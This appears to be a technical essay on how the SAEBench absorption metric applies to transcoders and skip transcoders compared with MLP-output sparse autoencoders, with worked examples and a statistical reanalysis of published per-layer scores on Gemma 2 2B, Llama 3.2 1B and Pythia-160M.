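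The difference between what a latent reads and what it writes could matter a good deal in a transcoder. An MLP may read the first letter to write something else, such as a guess about how the next token is spelled. A latent that approximates this computation will fire on words that begin with S but write nothing about S. It would rank highly in k-sparse probing and in a search by encoder direction, but contribute nothing to the sum that the projection metric calculates.

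The following example uses invented numbers for the token "storm" and a transcoder without a skip connection, with three active latents. The reader latent fires on S words but adds no information about the letter to the output. The writer latent fires on most S words and adds the letter's direction to the output. The storm latent fires only on variants of "storm" and adds a small amount of the same direction. Each of the three middle rows gives one latent's activation multiplied by the projection of its decoder direction onto the probe.

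| | MLP-input probe | MLP-output probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter content of the model's own vector | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Reader latent supplies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer latent supplies | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Storm latent supplies | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Score if the reader is the main latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score if the writer is the main latent | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The transcoder behaves identically in every cell, but the published SAEBench formula gives scores from 0.17 to 1. Everything the writer supplies counts as absorption when the reader is the main latent, while the score depends on the probe when the writer is the main latent. The MLP-input column is the hardest to justify because it compares what the latents write with a vector they were never trained to produce.

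For a transcoder, the MLP-output probe seems the best default. A sensible way to choose the main latents is to run k-sparse probing, then keep only the latents that add a positive amount of the letter's direction, on average, over the training tokens where they fire. This rule would drop the reader and keep the writer. If no main latent remains for a letter, the dictionary has no letter latent to absorb, and that should be reported instead of an absorption score of 1. The MLP-output SAE in the comparison should go through the same steps.

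The ablation metric might avoid these choices because it relies on the model's answer, but a single transcoder latent may have too little effect on that answer. A researcher could run the transcoder in place of the MLP, add its error back, and set one latent at a time to zero. However, the letter also travels in the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP. In the example, switching off the storm latent removes 0.1 of the 3.0 units that the residual-stream probe detects, which would probably not shift the model's answer by the required margin. An MLP-output SAE has the same limitation because its latents account for the same output, so comparing the two would be fair, though there might be very little absorption to compare. A residual-stream SAE would reach the threshold more easily because its latents account for the whole vector.

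### When a silent latent is correct

Now suppose the first letter of "storm" is already represented in the residual stream and the MLP writes nothing about it. A perfect transcoder should write nothing about it either, so its first-letter latent should be inactive.

With a residual-stream probe, the published SAEBench formula would count this as complete absorption. The probe classifies the token correctly and the main latents supply none of the 2.4 units, so the score is 1 if any unrelated latent happens to supply even 0.01.

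At a layer that never writes first-letter information, a perfect transcoder's score could average close to 1 over all tokens. It would then look much worse than a residual-stream SAE, whose latents do have to represent the 2.4 units.

The beta version of SAEBench, which requires a minimum share of 0.4, fails in the opposite direction by missing real absorption. In a clear case of absorption, the writer latent doesn't fire on "storm" and the storm latent supplies everything the layer writes about the letter. With the MLP-output probe, the storm latent's share is 0.8 out of 0.8, or 1.0, so the token counts as absorbed. With the residual-stream probe, its share is 0.6 out of 3.0, or 0.2, so the token doesn't count. The beta rule with a residual-stream probe could therefore make a transcoder look nearly free of absorption because earlier layers had already written most of the information about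 the letter.

An MLP-output probe avoids both errors, provided the test also sets a minimum for what the layer writes. A workable rule is to include a token only if $y \cdot p$ is clearly higher than it is for most tokens that begin with other letters. Without a minimum, an output with 0.01 units of the letter could still produce a score of 1. Whether a token qualifies depends on the language model and the probe, so a transcoder and an SAE on the same MLP are tested on the same tokens. The results should include the number of qualifying tokens, because a low absorption rate on 40 tokens is weak evidence.

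This rule also works when a layer writes the letter for only some words. A letter latent should stay off for the other words, but an MLP-input probe would count each of them as a miss.

### Letters that pass through the skip connection

In a skip transcoder, the letter can reach the output without appearing in any latent. The probe is linear, so if it can find the letter in the MLP input, a linear map can copy that letter to the output. The projection of the predicted output on the MLP-output probe direction $p$ has three parts:

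$$\hat y \cdot p = \underbrace{\sum_i z_i\, d_i \cdot p}_{\text{latents}} + \underbrace{p \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,x}_{\text{skip connection}} + \underbrace{b_{\text{dec}} \cdot p}_{\text{constant}}$$

The constant is the same on every token, so it can't distinguish one letter from another. The skip term can, but the SAEBench formula leaves it out.

Suppose the MLP writes 0.8 units of the letter on "storm", as before. The skip connection supplies 0.7, the storm latent supplies 0.1 and the letter latent is silent. The SAEBench absorption score is $0.1/(0.1+0) = 1$, although the storm latent carries only an eighth of the letter. Most of the letter has gone through the skip connection, so it would be wrong to call this absorption. But calling it a success would also be misleading if the dictionary is meant to have a latent that shows when the letter is present.

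Reporting the skip connection's share separately, here 0.7 out of 0.8, shows how much of the letter was left for the latents to represent. The test can then identify which latents represented it. The absorbing latents' share of everything the MLP writes, $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, is also worth reporting beside the usual score. If this share is lower in a skip transcoder than in an ordinary transcoder, the two sets of numbers show whether the skip transcoder's letter latents fire more reliably or whether the skip matrix writes what the latents would otherwise have written.

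A related check needs only one multiplication per letter. Since

$$p \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,x = (W_{\text{skip}}^{\top} p) \cdot x$$

the vector $W_{\text{skip}}^{\top} p$ is the direction in the MLP input that the skip connection turns into the letter at the output. If that direction is close to the MLP-input probe for the same letter, the skip connection is passing the letter through.

### Adding the identity

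Paulo and colleagues' "residual stream transcoder" looks like a way to avoid a separate test for transcoders. Adding the identity matrix $I$ to the skip connection gives

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,z + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_{\text{dec}} = \hat y + x$$

If $x$ is the residual stream before the MLP, the new output approximates the residual stream after it, which is the vector that a residual-stream SAE would reproduce. Many transcoders instead read the rescaled vector that enters the MLP, and for those the unscaled residual stream has to be added in place of $x$. The Pythia models, one of which Paulo and colleagues used, run attention and the MLP in parallel from the same point in the residual stream. The vector after the layer therefore also contains the output of attention, which the converted transcoder would lack.

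The conversion does not change what the latents do. In the "storm" example without a skip connection, the residual stream after the layer has 3.0 units of the letter. The identity path now supplies 2.4 of them, and the latents supply the other 0.6, as before. With the writer as the main latent, the score on the residual-stream probe is still $0.1/0.6 = 0.17$, because the formula adds up only latents. A residual-stream SAE has the same target as the converted transcoder but no identity path, so its latents would have to represent all 3.0 units.

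Conversion can also make reconstruction look better than it is. Adding the same vector to the prediction and the target leaves the squared error unchanged, but researchers usually divide that error by the variance of the target, and the residual stream often varies far more than the output of one MLP. If it had ten times the variance, a relative error of 0.20 would become 0.02 with no improvement in the transcoder. The relative error on the MLP output is therefore more useful.

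*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a paper on detecting reasoning errors in a model's traced computation, describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that are trained from the start to read the residual stream before the MLP and reconstruct it after the MLP. They have 131,072 latents, with 128 active on each token, and the description includes no skip connection. Their latents have to represent the letter content from earlier layers as well as anything the MLP adds, so the residual-stream version of the SAEBench test suits them much better than it suits a converted skip transcoder.

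Paulo and colleagues could not carry over SAEBench's unlearning and concept-erasure tests to transcoders, because these tests assume that the latents they edit account for the concept in the activation. For unlearning, SAEBench finds latents that fire more on biology text than on ordinary text and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. For concept erasure, it sets a small group of latents to zero and measures what a probe can still detect. A transcoder's latents account for at most what one MLP wrote about the concept. The concept can therefore remain in the residual stream after the edit, and in a skip transcoder the linear map may also keep writing it.

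### What the published scores measured

The SAEs in Karvonen and colleagues' paper read the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and the test takes its probe direction from the same activations.

The documentation of the two software packages does not establish which activations or directions Paulo and colleagues used for their transcoders. According to SAEBench's documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a custom dictionary needs an encoding function, a decoding function and a few configuration values. The worked example uses a single hook point, in the residual stream after a layer. A transcoder could meet the requirements and still receive the wrong input. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* documents the training library of EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' paper. The library trains SAEs on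 the residual stream by default, but it also accepts other hook points and can train transcoders. Its documentation describes no absorption test.

It is also unclear which version of SAEBench produced the transcoder scores. Paulo and colleagues cite the benchmark as it stood in January 2025, when only the beta was out. Karvonen and colleagues released version 1.0 that March and warned that new evaluations "qualitatively alter some of our earlier findings". If the transcoder scores came from the beta rule and a residual-stream probe, the 0.4 requirement would have hidden much of any absorption, but with an MLP-output probe it might have hidden very little. Comparisons with newer SAEBench results won't be reliable until it is known which probe and which rule produced these scores.

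### Matching the two dictionaries

Even with the right test, a difference in absorption could come from the way someone trained the dictionaries. A fair comparison needs to control at least the following:

- The site. The SAE should learn from the output of the same MLP that the transcoder imitates. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that SAEs trained on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output of a single layer captured different features. SAEBench's own baseline SAEs are on the residual stream, so they can't fill this role.
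- L0. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six values from 20 to 640 at each width, though dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty only get near such targets.
- Width. Both dictionaries should have the same number of latents. EleutherAI's library normally sets this number as a multiple of the width of the hook point's output, so an SAE on the MLP's wider inner layer would get more latents than a transcoder with the same setting. A skip matrix also adds parameters. In Gemma 2 2B it has as many weights as 1,152 additional latents.
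- Training tokens. SAEBench trained all of its SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Special tokens need the same treatment in both dictionaries. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* reports that the marker at the start of a text made transcoder training less stable, and its training data leave that marker out.
- Random seeds. Several training runs of each kind show whether a difference is larger than the variation between two copies of the same design.
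- Reconstruction error. It should appear next to every absorption score, because matching L0 and width doesn't equalise it. In Korznikov and colleagues' small sparse model, the transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the matched SAE's.

The scoring rule and its thresholds also have to be the same. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* allows up to three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, which matches neither the SAEBench beta nor the published version. Replacing the probe with a random direction, as in Dvořák's check on capitalised words, would show how much of the score comes from chance overlap. This is especially useful for transcoders, because the MLP may write so little information about the letter that chance overlap makes up much of the score.

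Initialisation is harder to match. Karvonen and colleagues initialise each SAE's decoder as the transpose of its encoder, which they found important for avoiding dead latents. This has no clear meaning for a transcoder, whose encoder and decoder belong to different spaces, and Paulo and colleagues start the decoder at zero instead. Counting the dead latents in each dictionary would at least show whether this difference had a large effect.

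*DifFRACT* is a good example of a matched design. It uses FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generating model that processes image and text in separate streams. For each stream at an early, a middle and a late block, it trains three transcoders and three SAEs with different sparsity penalties, making 36 networks in total. The transcoders and SAEs have the same architecture and training setup and differ only in their objective. At matched L0, the transcoders' reconstruction error was similar to the SAEs' or modestly lower in all six combinations of block and stream. *DifFRACT* did not test for absorption, and its results don't show which kind of dictionary absorbs more, since absorption can occur even when reconstruction error is low.

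## What the published benchmark comparison found

In January 2025, Paulo and colleagues published absorption scores for MLP-output SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders in an appendix to the paper that introduced skip transcoders. The scores cover 18 layers of three language models. On average, skip transcoders absorbed about as much as SAEs in two of the models and somewhat more in the third. But individual layers differ enormously, some favouring the SAE and others the skip transcoder, and the tables include only one dictionary of each kind per layer.

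### The dictionaries

Pythia-160M, the smallest of the three models, is the only one with absorption scores for ordinary transcoders as well as SAEs and skip transcoders. For Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, the comparison is between SAEs and skip transcoders. All the SAEs reconstruct MLP outputs, so at each layer they have the same target as the transcoders.

All the dictionaries use TopK with $k$ at 32, 64 or 128, and have between 32,768 and 131,072 latents. The training loss was squared error alone, without the second term that many TopK recipes add to revive latents that have stopped firing. Each dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens, from the Pile for Pythia and from RedPajama v2, a large collection of web text, for the other two models. SAEBench's own SAEs were trained on 500 million, so short training is unlikely to explain any odd scores.

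Paulo and colleagues don't give the width or $k$ of the dictionaries in the absorption tables. The tables do list how much the model's loss rises when a dictionary's output replaces the MLP's, and these increases are close to those in the main text for $k = 32$. For Llama 3.2 1B, the loss in the main text rises by 1.5% with the SAE and 1.0% with the skip transcoder, and the appendix has the same two figures for four of the eight layers it covers. The absorption scores therefore probably come from dictionaries with 32 active latents per token, which is near the sparse end of the usual range, where SAEs absorb the most.

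The paper's case for transcoders rests mainly on a different measurement. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 examples on which a latent fired and wrote an explanation of it. The same model then used the explanation to predict which of 100 new excerpts made the latent fire, and half of them did. On Gemma 2 2B, prediction accuracy was 75.8% for SAE latents and 79.6% for skip transcoder latents. On Pythia-160M with $k = 32$, it was 70.2% for SAEs, 78.7% for transcoders and 80.9% for skip transcoders. Skip transcoders also disturbed the model less, raising Gemma's loss by 0.53% compared with 1.60% for the SAE.

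These results are good reasons to prefer transcoders for many purposes, but they are weak evidence about absorption. Each accuracy figure is an average over about 500 latents from a dictionary of up to 131,072, so few of those latents can be general ones like "starts with S". The explanations also come only from examples where the latent fired. A dictionary could therefore do well on this test even if its letter latents fail to fire on a third of the words that start with their letter.

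### The scores by layer

The table below gives the published absorption scores, multiplied by 100. Lower scores mean less absorption. The last two columns show how much of the variance in the MLP's output each dictionary explains.

| Model and layer | SAE absorption | Transcoder absorption | Skip transcoder absorption | Variance explained, SAE (%) | Variance explained, skip transcoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
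| Gemma 2 2B, 10 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | – | 28.6 ± 13.3 | 16.5 | 67.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 14 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | – | 25.0 ± 18.4 | 17.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | – | 53.3 ± 19.6 | 20.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 24.4 ± 22.0 | – | 18.8 ± 29.5 | 21.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0 | 80.7 ± 12.7 | – | 4.7 ± 2.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2 | 30.2 ± 22.1 | – | 42.3 ± 5.1 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 4 | 46.7 ± 19.4 | – | 60.7 ± 27.5 | 63.3 | 81.2 |
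| Llama 3.2 1B, 6 | 82.6 ± 8.7 | – | 36.0 ± 14.6 | 57.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 8 | 66.1 ± 12.7 | – | 75.1 ± 10.3 | 63.3 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 10 | 44.7 ± 21.0 | – | 52.3 ± 16.2 | 69.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 12 | 9.4 ± 11.0 | – | 45.4 ± 18.9 | 71.1 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 14 | 0.1 ± 0.4 | – | 52.0 ± 19.9 | 71.1 | 75.8 |
| Pythia-160M, 0 | 95.5 ± 5.9 | 54.1 ± 10.5 | 60.3 ± 16.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
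| Pythia-160M, 2 | 14.5 ± 14.3 | 47.4 ± 19.2 | 33.5 ± 14.8 | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 19.3 ± 18.7 | 62.2 ± 26.2 | 40.5 ± 17.5 | 75.9 | 87.4 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 | 8.2 ± 15.8 | 15.6 ± 18.9 | 31.3 ± 25.7 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 8 | 18.1 ± 16.8 | 82.9 ± 23.6 | 45.1 ± 21.7 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 36.4 ± 28.9 | 30.5 ± 29.9 | 33.9 ± 25.1 | 86.5 | 88.8 |

Paulo and colleagues don't average over layers. Doing the arithmetic on their scores gives this:

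| Layers averaged | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, all 4 | 30.0 | – | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, all 8 | 45.1 | – | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, without layer 0 | 40.0 | – | 52.0 |
| Pythia-160M, all 6 | 32.0 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Pythia-160M, without layer 0 | 19.3 | 47.7 | 36.9 |

On Gemma and Llama, the SAE and the skip transcoder are about one point apart. On Pythia, the skip transcoder is nearly 9 points worse than the SAE, and the ordinary transcoder is nearly 17 points worse. The skip transcoder has the lower score in 7 of the 18 layers.

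Layer 0 has a large effect on these averages. The two are nearly tied on Llama only because the skip transcoder is 76 points better at layer 0, while it is 12 points worse on average across the other seven layers. On Pythia, leaving out layer 0 doubles the skip transcoder's disadvantage.

Layer 0 may need to be treated separately. Pythia's MLP layers run in parallel with attention, so the MLP at layer 0 reads only the token's embedding, and its output depends only on which token it is. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 32,768 latents can give a large share of the tokens their own latents. Those latents would carry the first letter along with everything else about the token, which would explain how the SAE can account for 99.4% of the variance and still score 95.5 on absorption. In Llama, attention comes before the MLP, but at layer 0 the MLP's input still depends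 heavily on the token itself.

The skip transcoder's score of 4.7 at Llama's layer 0 is harder to interpret. Its letter latents may fire reliably, or its linear map may be writing the first letter, leaving little for the latents to absorb. The published score can't distinguish between these two cases.

Leaving out layer 0 shows that one layer out of eight can change whether Llama's skip transcoders look equal to its SAEs or clearly worse. The averages without layer 0 aren't the correct ones either, because dropping a layer after seeing its scores makes it easy to get the conclusion one wants.

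### Four descriptions of the same tables

Paulo and colleagues describe these results in four places, and the descriptions don't agree. In the list of contributions, they write that SAEBench shows "improved quality in both latent-level phenomena like absorption" and sparse probing. In the results section, they report "similar feature absorption behavior" in SAEs and transcoders but call the results noisy. Under future work, they say both kinds of transcoder can exhibit absorption "just as much as SAEs". In the appendix, they say they don't expect transcoders to outperform SAEs on absorption.

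The claim of improved quality doesn't fit the tables. The skip transcoder has a worse (higher) average score than the SAE on all three models, and the ordinary transcoder's average on Pythia is worse still. The sparse probing results fit the claim slightly better. The skip transcoder outperforms the SAE at five of Pythia's six layers, but the SAE outperforms it at layers 10, 14 and 18 of Gemma.

"Similar" and "noisy" is the best of the four descriptions. The skip transcoder scores 3.7 points higher than the SAE on average across all 18 layers, but the gap varies so much between layers that the standard error is 7.3 points. A 95% interval runs from about 12 points lower to 19 points higher, and it is probably too narrow because layers of the same model aren't independent samples. Winning 7 of the 18 layers isn't informative either, since a split at least that uneven would occur about half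 the time if a coin toss decided each layer.

But an interval that wide is also poor evidence that the two kinds of dictionary absorb equally. The SAEs' average over the 18 layers is 37.4, so the tables are consistent with skip transcoders absorbing anywhere from a third less than SAEs to half more. "Just as much as SAEs" is fair if it means that transcoders can have severe absorption, which they plainly can, but too strong if it means that the two rates are the same.

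Paulo and colleagues also use their discussion of future work to offer a reason to expect equal absorption. They argue that a transcoder only changes the SAE's objective and so can't remove inefficiencies in training, and they cite the similar firing frequencies of SAE and skip transcoder latents as a sign that the two work alike. The firing frequencies add little support, because two dictionaries can have the same distribution of frequent and rare latents even if one's S latent fires on every S word and the other's misses many of them. According to the caption to the frequency plots, transcoders also have fewer latents that fire very often and more that fire rarely. Rare latents are the ones that absorb, although having more of them doesn't imply more absorption.

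### How large the differences between layers are

Paulo and colleagues don't explain the figure after the ± sign. It is probably the standard deviation across letters, because SAEBench scores each letter separately and outputs the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Scores can differ a good deal between letters. In the Matryoshka SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the letter C scores 20.7 and the letter A scores 0.5, with a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 5.3 across all letters. The mean weights every letter equally, so X, with 103 usable tokens, counts as much as S, with 2,860.

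If that reading is right, and all 26 letters are in the average, the standard error of the gap between two dictionaries is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{SAE}}^2 + s_{\text{skip}}^2}{26}}$$

where $s$ is the figure after the ± sign. For layer 18 of Gemma this gives $\sqrt{(23.7^2 + 19.6^2)/26} = 6.0$, and the gap of 27.0 points is 4.5 times as large. In 10 of the 18 layers the gap is more than three standard errors, with the skip transcoder worse in seven of them and better in three. These are the most striking cases:

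| Layer | Skip transcoder minus SAE | Standard error | Size of the gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0 | −76.0 | 2.6 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 6 | −46.6 | 3.3 | 14 |
| Pythia-160M, 0 | −35.2 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | +27.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 12 | +36.0 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 14 | +51.9 | 3.9 | 13 |

If the ± figures are already standard errors, the evidence for a difference is much weaker. The gap at Gemma's layer 18 would be less than one standard error, but the gaps at Llama's layers 6 and 14 would still each be more than two and a half standard errors, in opposite directions.

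Differences between letters can't account for gaps like these. The spread over letters indicates how precisely the test measured one trained dictionary, but not what a second training run of the same design would have scored. If a second run could easily differ by 30 or 40 points, we would expect reversals between layers even if transcoders and SAEs absorb equally on average.

Variation that large is plausible because most letters have only one or two main latents, so the score depends on a few dozen of the dictionary's 131,072 latents. If one run learns a usable latent for a letter and the next run doesn't, that letter's score can go from near 0 to near 100. This moves the average by about $100/26 = 3.8$ points, which is close to the average gap between skip transcoders and SAEs over all 18 layers.

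Dictionaries also vary a lot between runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of an SAE's latents reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski report similar variation in transcoders. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, some 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and about 7,600 of those tracked a single MLP neuron. In one with a million latents, about 22,000 had a match. The words that get their own latents, and therefore the tokens on which a letter latent fails to fire, probably change between runs too. Averaging over thousands of tokens will smooth out much of that variation, but not the loss of a letter latent.

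The main text of Paulo and colleagues also shows a small sign of unstable training. Raising $k$ from 32 to 64 should make a dictionary more accurate, and on Pythia-160M it did for the SAE and the skip transcoder. But the ordinary transcoder got worse, raising the model's loss by 1.46% at $k=64$ compared with 1.23% at $k=32$.

The SAE's scores fall steadily from layer 6 to layer 14 of Llama: 82.6, 66.1, 44.7, 9.4 and 0.1. Five unrelated scores would come out in descending order only once in 120 tries on average, so something about the layers may well be involved, not only chance. The skip transcoder's scores over the same layers follow no such pattern.

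The SAE's score of 0.1 at layer 14 is suspicious because it means that almost no letter shows any absorption. The skip transcoder at that layer has the same target and scores 52.0, so the SAE's low score is hard to explain by the MLP writing too little about first letters for the test to count anything. One test seems unlikely to give both results unless the SAE happened to learn excellent letter latents or the test used a different probe for each network. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the projection metric as more consistent across layers than ablation. That is true of the scoring rule, but it doesn't make the scores comparable if the probe changes with the kind of dictionary.

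### What an audit of the noise would involve

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which David Chanin published in May 2026, shows how to find out whether a gap between two benchmark scores means anything. Chanin, who was also the first author of the original absorption paper, began by running each test five times on one fixed SAE, changing only the random seed. If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, then two SAEs with one score each have to differ by about

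$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For sparse probing with a single latent, $s$ was 0.009, so a gap below 0.035 means little. SAEBench fixes the random seed by default, because Karvonen and colleagues wanted every result to be reproducible. Running a test again with the default settings therefore isn't a check on its noise.

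Chanin then trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each with three random seeds, to test whether the benchmark could distinguish the four designs despite variation between training runs. Only 7 of 34 scores did so better than chance, and 4 of those 7 measure reconstruction. On nine of the other 27 scores, each seed produced a different winner. Someone who had trained each design only once could not have known that the winner depended on the seed.

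He left absorption out of the audit on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. This work therefore provides no published $s$ for absorption, either for repeated tests or for repeated training. Dvořák did examine the absorption metric, but he compared two scoring rules on existing SAEs and didn't measure how much the score varies between runs.

Under Chanin's formula, the largest gaps would count as real differences only if absorption varied little between training runs. The standard deviation would have to be below 6.9 points for the 27-point gap at Gemma's layer 18, and below 11.9 points for the 46.6-point gap at Llama's layer 6. Measuring it would mean training perhaps five SAEs and five skip transcoders at one layer, a modest amount of work compared with the 18 layers already covered.

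The absorption metric can give clear results when there are enough dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs and found clear differences between designs on absorption and spurious correlation removal (a test of whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted concept), with Matryoshka SAEs ahead by 30–40%. This offers some reassurance about the absorption metric, but Chanin's audit later found spurious correlation removal to be one of the two least reliable tests in the suite.

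### Unequal reconstruction

The dictionaries in these tables also differ in how well they reproduce the MLP's output, most of all on Gemma, where the SAEs explain 17% to 22% of the variance and the skip transcoders explain 67% to 82%. An SAE that leaves four-fifths of the variance unexplained may have lost much of the information about first letters in the layer's output, and an absorption score doesn't measure that loss.

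Suppose the MLP writes 1.0 units of the S direction on some word. In one dictionary, the main latent and a word latent each supply 0.5. In another, each supplies 0.1 and the remaining 0.8 is missing. The published SAEBench formula still gives both dictionaries a score of 0.5. The similar scores on Gemma, 30.0 and 31.4, therefore compare latents that have to account for very different amounts of the output.

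The skip transcoder's figure includes everything the linear map contributes. Paulo and colleagues suggest that future work compare the skip connection with a purely linear approximation of the MLP. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 67% to 82% comes from the latents.

The fairest comparison in the tables is between the SAEs and the ordinary transcoders on Pythia. These transcoders have no linear map to complicate the comparison, and they explain 99.4%, 80.7%, 74.3%, 77.8%, 85.2% and 84.4% of the variance at layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, never more than about 3 points less than the SAEs. The transcoders do worse than the SAEs in four of the six layers, by 33, 43, 7 and 65 points at layers 2, 4, 6 and 8.

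That is the paper's strongest evidence that transcoders absorb more than SAEs, but it isn't very strong. Karvonen and colleagues trust the test least on Pythia-160M. Reader latents, which detect a letter without writing it, could also raise the transcoders' scores, whereas an MLP-output SAE can only detect letters already in the output. If reader latents did raise the scores, the gap comes from how the test chose its main latents and is little evidence of a difference in absorption.

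Shabalin and Piotrowski show with an example that sparse probing can badly mislead about what a unit represents. They tested it on 1,500 two-word phrases, using transcoder latents and individual MLP neurons. The selected neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect. But in the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, the neurons almost never fired on the phrase, while the transcoder latents did for 75.6% of the phrases.

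### Which SAEs the tables are about

The tables contain no residual-stream SAE, so they can't show whether switching from residual-stream SAEs to transcoders would increase or decrease absorption.

In discussing sparse probing, Paulo and colleagues call it surprising that transcoders compete with SAEs at "compressing the residual stream", although neither network in their comparison does this. They recommend transcoders over residual-stream SAEs because of an earlier finding that residual-stream SAEs at neighbouring layers learn very similar latents, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. This is a sensible argument about saving compute, but it doesn't concern absorption.

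Comparing these scores with SAEBench's residual-stream results wouldn't fill the gap. The two sets of experiments overlap only at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, where Paulo and colleagues report 18.1 for the SAE, 82.9 for the transcoder and 45.1 for the skip transcoder. The two teams also trained their dictionaries differently and may have used different versions of the scoring rule.

### Later measurements

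*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is the best source for a second set of scores. It uses the SAEBench absorption fraction, and its dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B include both MLP SAEs and ordinary transcoders from Gemma Scope. Even on the same language model, this would not replicate the earlier experiment, because the dictionaries differ. The Gemma Scope dictionaries have about 16,000 latents and an L0 close to 100, while the earlier ones probably had 131,072 latents and an L0 of 32. Higher L0 is associated with lower absorption in SAEs, so lower scores would be unsurprising for either kind of dictionary.

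The same work illustrates why such comparisons are rare. The researchers had to pick the Gemma Scope transcoders by hand because no one had designated a standard set and the usual software couldn't yet load them. The ones they chose for the first five layers have L0 values from 87 to 115. The researchers knew of no public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Pythia-70M.

Other recent comparisons don't measure absorption, but one bears on it indirectly. In the small sparse language model studied in *Sparse Transformer*, the transcoder's decoder directions matched the true ones better than the SAE's did. Absorption would weaken that match, because a latent that writes perpendicular parent and child features in equal amounts has a cosine of about 0.71 with each. The result is therefore consistent with less absorption in the transcoder, though an SAE can miss the true directions for many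 other reasons. The ranking also held in further runs with three random seeds per setting, a kind of repetition the absorption tables lack.

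## Counting splits as dictionaries grow

The benchmark comparison has one dictionary of each kind per layer, so it can't show how splitting or absorption changes as a transcoder gets wider. In SAEs, wider dictionaries reconstruct better but also tend to absorb more. For transcoders, the most detailed evidence on width comes from a study that instead measured how closely their latents match the neurons of the MLP they imitate.

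### The F1 jump

Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues (2023) first described splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where wider SAEs often learned more specific versions of the latents in narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues turned this observation into a count for each letter, using the same k-sparse probes that pick the main latents for the absorption test. They add latents to the probe one at a time and stop when an extra latent raises F1 by 0.03 or less. With $F_1(k)$ for the score of the probe on the top $k$ latents, the count is

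$$s = \min\{\,k \geq 1 : F_1(k+1) - F_1(k) \leq 0.03\,\}$$

A count of 1 means no split. The letters L and N show the difference in a layer-0 Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. For L, adding the second latent raises F1 sharply because one latent covers lowercase tokens and the other covers capitals, so L counts as split. For N, adding latents hardly changes F1, so the count is 1. Chanin and colleagues set the threshold at 0.03 after inspecting cases like L, where a real split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

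If every latent fires only on tokens with the right letter, $F_1 = 2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the share of the letter's tokens that the latents cover together. A main latent that covers 80% of them scores 0.889. To meet the threshold for a split, a second latent must raise that score by 0.03, which requires covering about another 5% of the letter's tokens.

The SAEBench result file cited earlier has 2,860 usable tokens for S, so 5% is 143 tokens. A latent for "short" covers only a few spellings of one word, so it stays outside the main group, and the absorption test can count it as a substitute. X has 103 usable tokens, so 5% is about five. A latent for one word and its variants could reach that, and the test would then treat it as part of a split. The same behaviour can therefore count as absorption for a common letter and as splitting for a rare one.

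The count is also capped, at 15 latents in Chanin and colleagues' work and at 10 in SAEBench. If 20 latents shared a letter equally, each new one would still add more than 0.03 at either cap, so the count would understate the split.

Using the F1 jump to count splits in a transcoder also requires checking what text activates the counted latents, because a latent can help a probe without representing the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski used probes for common two-word phrases to test two transcoders of the same width on Qwen 3 4B, one with plain TopK and one with a Matryoshka objective. The probes did about equally well on both, but the text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the phrase in 21.7% of cases for the Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for the plain one.

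### Wider SAEs

In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found more splitting at lower L0 and more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. They compared absorption in residual-stream SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000.

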